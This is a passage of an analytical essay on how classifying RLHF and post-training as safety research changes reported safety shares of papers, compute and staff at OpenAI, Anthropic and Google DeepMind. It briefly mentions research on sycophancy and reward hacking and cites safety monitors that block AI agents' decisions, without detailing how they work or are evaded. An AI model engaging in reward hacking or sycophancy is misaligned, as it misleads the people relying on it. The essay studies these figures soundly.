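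The researchers mostly use a count that divides each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half the paper and half its citations. By this count, the companies have 255 safety papers out of 1,527, or about 17%. If alignment made up 39% of those 255, the same proportion as human feedback in Delaney and colleagues' study, removing it would lower the share to about 10%. This estimate is rough because the two studies define their categories differently.

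Whether reinforcement learning from human feedback counts as safety research probably affects citation counts more than paper counts, because a few papers on post-training are extremely well known. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any university in their sample. They attribute the lead mainly to work on alignment and testing, and say that applied alignment research helped make OpenAI's and Anthropic's products prominent. When they counted papers, most of the companies' lead disappeared, though Google DeepMind still published more safety papers than any of the universities.

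| Company | Citations per paper | Total citations | Generative-AI papers, divided by authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 278 | 17,709 | 64 |
| Meta | 196 | 12,584 | 64 |
| Anthropic | 131 | 8,127 | 62 |
| Google DeepMind | 72 | 69,453 | 969 |
| Microsoft | 32 | 11,973 | 369 |

These totals cover all the companies' work on generative AI, including safety. They leave out the InstructGPT paper, which is at the centre of the argument over RLHF. Strauss and colleagues explain that it has about 13,000 citations and only OpenAI authors, but that their data contain only the earlier version from the website, with no citations. Adding 13,000 would raise OpenAI's total by 73%, to 30,709. If InstructGPT counted as safety research, it would supply at least 42% of OpenAI's safety citations, however many of the company's other papers also counted. OpenAI's place in a ranking of this kind would therefore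 depend heavily on how InstructGPT was classified.

### How a broad category makes other research look thin

Widening the alignment category to include human feedback raises a company's safety total and lowers every other category's share of it. The companies in Delaney and colleagues' study published ten robustness papers, whether or not RLHF counts as safety research. Including human feedback increases their safety total by 63%, from 49 papers to 80, and reduces robustness from a fifth of that total to an eighth. The same labelling decision could therefore lead to praise for a company's larger safety total and criticism of its smaller robustness share.

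Broad categories can also lower the counts in other categories, because all three studies put each safety paper in only one. Strauss and colleagues have a category for risks that appear once a product is in use, and its definition names sycophancy and persuasion. But the classifier put several papers on these subjects, including some fairly well-cited ones, under alignment or other headings, so the researchers searched for them separately using relevant words. After dividing by authorship, they found only six company papers on behavioural subjects such as sycophancy, persuasion and reward hacking.

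Their main conclusion is that companies neglect what happens after release. Only 4% of the companies' papers matched searches for high-risk uses and problems such as medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright. Because that figure comes from a keyword search, the conclusion depends less on the alignment category than it would if it came from comparing category sizes. But a search of titles and abstracts misses papers that deal with such a problem under another name or only in their results. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, tested InstructGPT for invented facts, toxic language and bias, and a study that allows one category per paper would probably count all of that as alignment.

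Some conclusions hold under either label. To help governments and charities find neglected subjects, Delaney and colleagues singled out model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design as areas that may progress slowly without outside support. These had one, no and two papers, so their shares are tiny even out of 49. But the label could mislead a funder about the largest category. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to keep putting substantial effort into human feedback, chiefly into techniques like RLHF that bring quick benefits, and they name usefulness as the greatest benefit. A funder who saw 31 papers and concluded that scalable oversight was well covered might be looking mostly at product research.

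### Errors, missing papers and shared credit

Excluding papers on human feedback removes 31 of the 80 papers in Delaney and colleagues' study, a larger change than the 19 papers added by correcting a serious programming error. Their first version had only 61 papers because faulty code had excluded some relevant papers from the preprint server. They completed the corrected version on 25 September 2024, but the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which published the study, still gives the older figure on its web page.

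Other papers remained missing after the correction. Conmy estimated that the provisional data left out about half of the Google DeepMind interpretability work he knew of from the period. He listed three papers that he thought should have counted and two blog posts comparable to Anthropic posts that the researchers had included. He also listed two papers that would qualify if interpretability were defined as broadly as human feedback. Delaney replied that the papers were not on the company's website and had not come up in the title search. He agreed that this was a limitation but declined to add them by hand because that would treat the companies inconsistently. For blog posts, the researchers had accepted each company's own view of what counts as a paper.

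Adding all seven items would raise interpretability's share from 24% to 30%, or 26 of 87 papers. Removing the human feedback papers as well would raise it to 46%, or 26 of 56. Conmy's additions alone raise the share by about six points, compared with fifteen for removing human feedback alone.

How a study assigns papers to organizations can matter even more for a single company's count. In the conference study, Google DeepMind has 107 safety papers if any author's affiliation counts, but 42 if the company must have led the work. OpenAI has 74 and Anthropic 51 by the first method. Delaney and colleagues' title search looked only at first authors, which is one reason it missed some of DeepMind's research on how AI systems cooperate and found zero papers on multi-agent safety. A paper with a university researcher as first author and several DeepMind co-authors could count toward DeepMind's total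 in one study but not in another.

### Research that companies do not publish

Paper counts include only released research, and companies have reasons to hold back both safety and capabilities work. Delaney and colleagues mention that rivals could use findings that make systems both safer and more capable, and that descriptions of defences might help attackers. Sometimes nobody wants to spend the time writing a paper. The concern about rivals applies directly to post-training. A better recipe for RLHF may be among a company's most valuable assets, and if its researchers keep it secret, no study will count it, either as safety research or in the total.

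Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, ran into this difficulty when measuring the safety share of three companies' publications. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and had a language model judge from the titles whether each was about safety. Anthropic's safety share had clearly fallen since 2023, while OpenAI's was rising. Finke was surprised to think that people assessing the companies by their current output might rank those two equally.

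Commenters on Finke's post gave reasons to doubt the comparison. His program had missed posts that Anthropic published only on a separate alignment website. Google DeepMind can also freely publish its many scientific projects unrelated to its main language models, which lowers its safety share. Most importantly, one commenter said, the companies rarely publish research that improves their most advanced models, so public data cannot show what fraction of the work on those models concerns safety. Finke had expected successful results to appear after about six months, but the commenter thought this seldom happened, though many companies still publish commercially useful safety work.

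A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose a company's researchers complete 100 projects in a year, of which 20 are safety research by anyone's standard, 30 concern post-training and 50 are other capabilities work. They publish all 20 safety projects, 5 of the post-training projects and 10 of the others, for a total of 35 papers.

| | Post-training excluded from safety | Post-training included |
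|---|---|---|
| Share of published papers | 20 of 35, or 57% | 25 of 35, or 71% |
| Share of all projects | 20 of 100, or 20% | 50 of 100, or 50% |

The published papers greatly overstate the company's focus on safety, whether or not RLHF counts as safety research. They also understate how much the label matters. Including RLHF adds 14 percentage points to the safety share of papers but 30 points to the safety share of projects, because most of the disputed work was never published.

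Secrecy can also make a trend misleading. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that publications on generative AI fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite a newspaper report that the company may be holding back research for competitive reasons, and suggest that its growing role in Google's Gemini products also contributed. If a company that published 20 safety papers and 80 capabilities papers began withholding half of the capabilities papers, its safety share would rise from 20% to 33% with no change in its safety research.

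Even a complete count of papers would give a small experiment the same weight as a two-year project. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said in the discussion of Stein-Perlman's post that counting papers was not a good way to compare safety research inside and outside the companies. He thought outside researchers had probably produced more safety progress in total, a judgement about quality that no count could confirm. Finke suggested weighting each publication by its number of authors, or by some other estimate of effort. For preference training, that would still leave out the staff who write no papers and the computing power used for each released model.

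## How the label changes reported shares of compute and staff

The share of compute a company uses for safety should be a better guide to its priorities than the share of its papers that are about safety, because it can leave a paper unpublished but has to pay for all the compute it uses. Compute is also where most of the money goes. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses on compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to The Indian Express's summary of Reuters' review of a draft of the company's share prospectus. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given figures for safety's share of compute, and an outside firm has tried to count safety staff. But each figure uses its own definition of safety, and it is usually unclear whether that definition includes post-training.

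### When RLHF was cheap

In 2022, classifying RLHF as safety or capabilities work made little difference to the share of compute counted as safety. OpenAI reported that tuning InstructGPT took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. Suppose a company used 100 units of compute on pretraining, 2 on RLHF and the instruction tuning before it, and 3 on other safety work. Its safety share would be 2.9% (3/105) if RLHF counts as capabilities work and 4.8% (5/105) if it counts as safety work.

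In Delaney and colleagues' count, human feedback made up 39% of the three companies' safety papers. RLHF needed many ideas and people but few processors, so classifying it as safety research greatly increased safety's share of papers but barely changed its share of compute.

Post-training has grown since then. For DeepSeek's R1, the growth came from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which is not RLHF in either sense. If other developers did the same, much of the growth in post-training was in work outside the original dispute over RLHF.

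The scale of post-training by 2026 is hard to determine. In Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Shane Downing examined the public version of Anthropic's prospectus. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion and free access to Claude at most $640 million, by his estimate, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The filing describes compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and Downing notes that Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split. The $5.93 billion combines pretraining, preference training and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks in one figure.

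### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI made the best-known promise of computing power in 2023, when it set up its Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work on aligning AI systems more capable than people. A Bloomberg columnist, republished in Mint, describes it as a promise to use 20% of OpenAI's computing power for safety research.

Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never gave the team the compute it had committed, and that executives had turned down the team's requests for it. The team published its experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation, but one of Fortune's sources said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. When Leike resigned, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after creating it.

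The wording matters because "safety research" is much wider than the problem the team was set up to solve. If ordinary RLHF counted towards the 20%, a company could get closer to its target just by training its next chatbot, without giving such a team any more processors. RLHF would have covered only a small part of the promise at InstructGPT's proportions, but it would cover far more at a company that spends heavily on post-training.

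A promise of this kind also needs to specify when the company's compute is measured. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute in the year it promises 20%, and its compute then quadruples every year. If the promise refers to the compute the company already has, the company owes 20 units, which are 5% of its compute a year later and 1.25% the year after that. If the promise refers to the compute the company has each year, it owes 80 units in the second year and 320 in the third.

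In February 2026, ten current and former OpenAI employees described a shift of resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected that account and said that long-term, foundational research still took the majority of the company's compute and investment. He did not say what share went to safety. "Foundational research" could mean a better reinforcement-learning algorithm or a method for supervising models on tasks people cannot check, so his statement is compatible with almost any safety share.

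Another 20% figure, easily confused with the promise, appeared in August 2026. OpenAI had begun monitoring its riskiest work with a new system that adds about 20% to the compute cost of whatever it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If the system covered work that used 30 of 100 units of compute, it would add 6 units, and monitoring would be 6/106, or 5.7%, of the total. OpenAI uses this compute for safety, and none of it is RLHF, but someone who counts only research would leave it out.

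### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic has given the most detailed figure. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that outsiders track how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Soni reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. For research that AI carried out itself, the figure was 12%.

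Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) gives the week as 13 to 20 July and lists alignment, interpretability and evaluation as examples of safety work. RLHF could fall under "alignment", since Anthropic has called developing it safety research. But Soni reports that Anthropic called its figures conservative because it had counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally, which suggests that RLHF was not counted as safety work.

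Soni does not report how post-training was classified, but under the rule the 6% probably leaves out most chat tuning, since a run that makes Claude more helpful advances capability at least as much as safety. A run devoted to refusals probably counts as safety.

The rule as reported covers only work that serves safety and capability equally, so it leaves open how to count a run that serves safety slightly more. Suppose 4 of a company's 100 units of compute go to pure safety work and 10 go to mixed runs that are 60% about safety. The company could report a safety share of 14% by counting the mixed runs wholly as safety, 10% by dividing them, or 4% by leaving them out, and it could call any of these methods careful.

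If the 6% safety share covers all of Anthropic's research compute, including AI-run research, then AI-run research used at most half of that compute, because half at a 12% safety share already makes 6%. If it used a quarter, the safety share of the remaining research was 4%.

One week is also a short sample. If a company uses 100 units of compute in an ordinary week, 6 of them for safety, its safety share falls from 6% to 4% in a week when a large pretraining run adds 50 units, even though its safety teams have the same compute as before. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor these measures, which would help if they can see data from many weeks.

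The description of the figure changed in press coverage. Ghaffary wrote in the Bloomberg article *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went toward "safety monitoring". The original figure was the share of research compute, not all compute, that went to safety work. Monitoring AI agents is a narrower job, which Anthropic measures separately. The company reported that its monitors had blocked about one in 47,000 of the agents' decisions.

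The reported share depends almost as much on the choice of total as on the choice of label. Downing's estimates put training, research and internal use at about 66% of Anthropic's compute bill, so 6% of research compute is roughly 4% of all compute. In money, 6% of $5.93 billion is about $356 million over half a year. This estimate is crude because it applies one week's share to six months, and because the $5.93 billion includes some use of Claude unrelated to research. If a tenth of the $5.93 billion went to preference training, changing its label would shift about $590 million between categories, which is more than the $356 million.

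The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus gave no amount for safety research and described the returns on safety investment as unclear. The prospectus also warned that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. That warning makes most sense if "safety research" excludes routine preference training, which is part of model development and so hardly competes with it.

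### Counting the people

When the companies declined to give staff numbers, the Bloomberg columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate them. In March 2026 the firm counted 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or at most 3.4%.

Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people who align AI tools with human values, keep them secure or stop them from sending users into psychosis. It included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Some of these people are probably not employees, so the 373 may include people whom the 11,000 leaves out.

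The pioneers of RLHF described their work as something close to aligning AI tools with human values, but the columnist does not explain how Glass.ai classified people who work on post-training. It might have counted an engineer whose profile mentions alignment but not a colleague doing similar work whose profile mentions chatbot quality. The same problem arises with the InstructGPT paper, which has two titles.

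OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low, though none offered a better one. Anthropic said that safety was "not siloed into one function" and that the figure of 119 for its staff materially understated the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI. This is a fair objection to counting job titles, but it is impossible to check without knowing how people spend their time, and even small shares would change the total a lot. If everyone outside the 373 spent a tenth of their time on safety, the four companies would have the equivalent of about 1,436 full-time safety workers, or 13% of staff.

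The fraction of a team counted as safety staff matters most for post-training teams. A company with 1,000 employees might have 30 in dedicated safety teams and 80 in post-training, 20 of whom work on refusals and honesty. Its safety share would be 3% without post-training, 5% with those 20 people, and 11% with the whole post-training team.

Mismatched dates can also distort a staff share. The blog thezvi's analysis of the prospectus puts Anthropic's headcount at about 5,300 at the end of September 2026. Dividing Glass.ai's count of 119 safety staff by that gives 2.2%, but the count is six months older, and a company growing quickly will have hired more safety staff since.

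A project can have few staff and use a lot of compute, or the reverse. The columnist cites Anthropic's constitution for Claude, an 84-page set of moral guidelines, as a sign of low investment because one person was its main author. A headcount would count that work as about one person, but if the company trains its models against the document, that person's writing can direct a great deal of compute. The Superalignment team had well-known researchers but could not get the processors it needed.

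| Figure | Share of what | What counts as safety | Does it include post-training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's promise, 20% | The company's computing power | Safety research | Not stated |
| OpenAI's monitoring, 20% | The work being monitored | The monitoring system | No |
| Anthropic, 6% | AI research compute in one week | Alignment, interpretability and evaluation, among others | Not stated, but evenly mixed work is left out |
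| Anthropic, 12% | Research compute used by AI itself | The same | The same |
| Glass.ai, at most 3.4% | Staff at four companies | Alignment, security and users' mental health, among others | Not stated |

### One budget under four rules

A hypothetical budget shows how much the label can change the reported share of compute used for safety research. Suppose a company uses 1,000 units of research compute in a year.

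| Work | Units |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, and experiments to improve it | 600 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 200 |
| Preference training for helpfulness and style | 100 |
| Training in refusals, honesty and asking before risky actions | 40 |
| Research on oversight, interpretability and evaluation | 60 |

A narrow rule that excludes all post-training counts only the last line, which gives 6%. A middle rule classifies each kind of training by the problem it addresses, which adds the 40 units for refusals, honesty and caution and gives 10%. A broad rule counts all preference training and gives 20%. If the company records post-training as a single line and counts all of it as safety, the share is 40%. Depending on the rule, the company could report the same safety share as Anthropic or claim to have kept OpenAI's promise without changing any of its work.

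When the company changes its plans, the effect on the reported share also depends on the rule. In each of the last three columns below, the company moves compute from pretraining to one kind of post-training.

| Rule | Starting budget | 40 more units for refusals, honesty and caution | 100 more for helpfulness | 200 more for checkable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: no post-training | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
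| Middle: by the problem addressed | 10% | 14% | 10% | 10% |
| Broad: all preference training | 20% | 24% | 30% | 20% |
| All post-training | 40% | 44% | 50% | 60% |

The broad rule inflates the share because it counts work that makes the company's chatbot more pleasant to use. Counting all post-training is worse, since a company could reach 60% by teaching its models to write better software. Excluding all post-training understates the share. The company could double its training in refusals and honesty without raising its share, even though a purely commercial developer would be likely to skimp on such training because it can make models somewhat less helpful. Under the narrow rule, a company could even raise its share by cutting refusal training and using the compute for interpretability.

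The middle rule does best in the table, but it is the hardest to apply because developers often train on all these aims in a single run. Suppose the 140 units of preference training are one run, in which two prompts in seven concern refusals, honesty or caution. Dividing the compute by number of prompts gives those aims 40 units, and the safety share is 10%. But a refusal is usually shorter than a full answer. If the safety answers average half the length of the others, they make up a sixth of the text, so dividing by length gives them about 23 units and the share falls to 8.3%. Under a rule that counts evenly mixed or mostly commercial runs as capabilities work, none of the run counts as safety and the share is 6%. Splitting the same work into two runs would bring the share back to 10%, though it might not make the model any safer.

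### What a company would have to disclose

The most detailed proposal for publishing how companies use compute comes from people who want to slow AI development. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every job it runs, with its owner, the chips it used and for how long. The company would then sort the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify.

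In Dean and Larsen's illustrative disclosure, capabilities research and development takes 64% of all compute and non-capabilities research 4%. Another 4% goes to classifiers that watch for misuse, and the rest serves customers, feeds back into training or sits idle. Non-capabilities work is 4/68 of research, or about 6%, much like Anthropic's figure, but Dean and Larsen use a stricter rule. Anthropic counted work as capabilities if it advanced safety and capabilities equally, whereas Dean and Larsen count anything that advances capabilities, even if it also helps safety. Under their rule, nearly all RLHF would count as capabilities work.

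In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) give a good reason for defining capabilities work strictly. A limit on capabilities work has to hold up when companies relabel their projects to escape it, so wrongly counting a safety project as capabilities does less damage than the opposite mistake. They point out that classifying everything an AI company does as capabilities work would be simple and hard to cheat, but would leave companies no spare compute for safety. Westover and Sheffield therefore propose exempting narrow safety work and narrow product development.

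A rule designed to limit capabilities work is a poor measure of commitment to safety. Because the rule exempts narrow product development, the non-capabilities total can include work that has nothing to do with safety. A strict reading could also exclude refusal training from that total, in which case the limit would apply to it too. Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little compute as negligible, which is sensible for their purpose, but InstructGPT's tuning might have been negligible by that standard, regardless of its commercial effect.

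Part of Dean and Larsen's proposal would still work for checking a safety share. They want companies to describe a random sample of, say, 30 non-capabilities projects, drawn in proportion to the compute they use. Suppose the company in the invented budget hid its 100 units of helpfulness training among its 60 units of safety research. Helpfulness training would then be 62.5% of the pool, and about 19 of the 30 descriptions would be of it. Splitting it into a hundred small projects wouldn't conceal it, because the sample is weighted by compute. A small deception would be harder to catch, because a project using 1% of the pool has only about a 26% chance of appearing in 30 draws.

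The auditing may be too imprecise for small shares. Dean and Larsen think a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error would be tolerable in a total of 64% but larger than the whole 4% for non-capabilities research. They also want companies to report the figures where false statements are punishable, first in the safety frameworks they publish under California's SB 53 and later in financial disclosures.

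For staff, a company would have to report time instead of job titles. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how researchers allocate their time, along with the share of research spending that goes on capital rather than labour. Its main concern is whether automated research will speed up capabilities more than safety, but time records would also answer Anthropic's complaint about Glass.ai. The records would need a line for post-training, with refusals and honesty separate from helpfulness. As AI agents do more of the research, even accurate time records will miss more of it, and compute will matter more.

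Outsiders could decide for themselves whether to count RLHF as safety research only if a company published the total it is dividing by, the period covered, separate amounts for the five kinds of work in the invented budget, and an explanation of how it divides mixed runs. Companies may object that rivals could infer something about their training methods from the size of each line. A company could reveal less by reporting only its safety share under the narrow, middle and broad rules, which for the invented company would be 6%, 10% and 20%. An auditor would still have to see the full breakdown, because the difference between 6% and 10% depends on how the company divides a run that only its own engineers can inspect.
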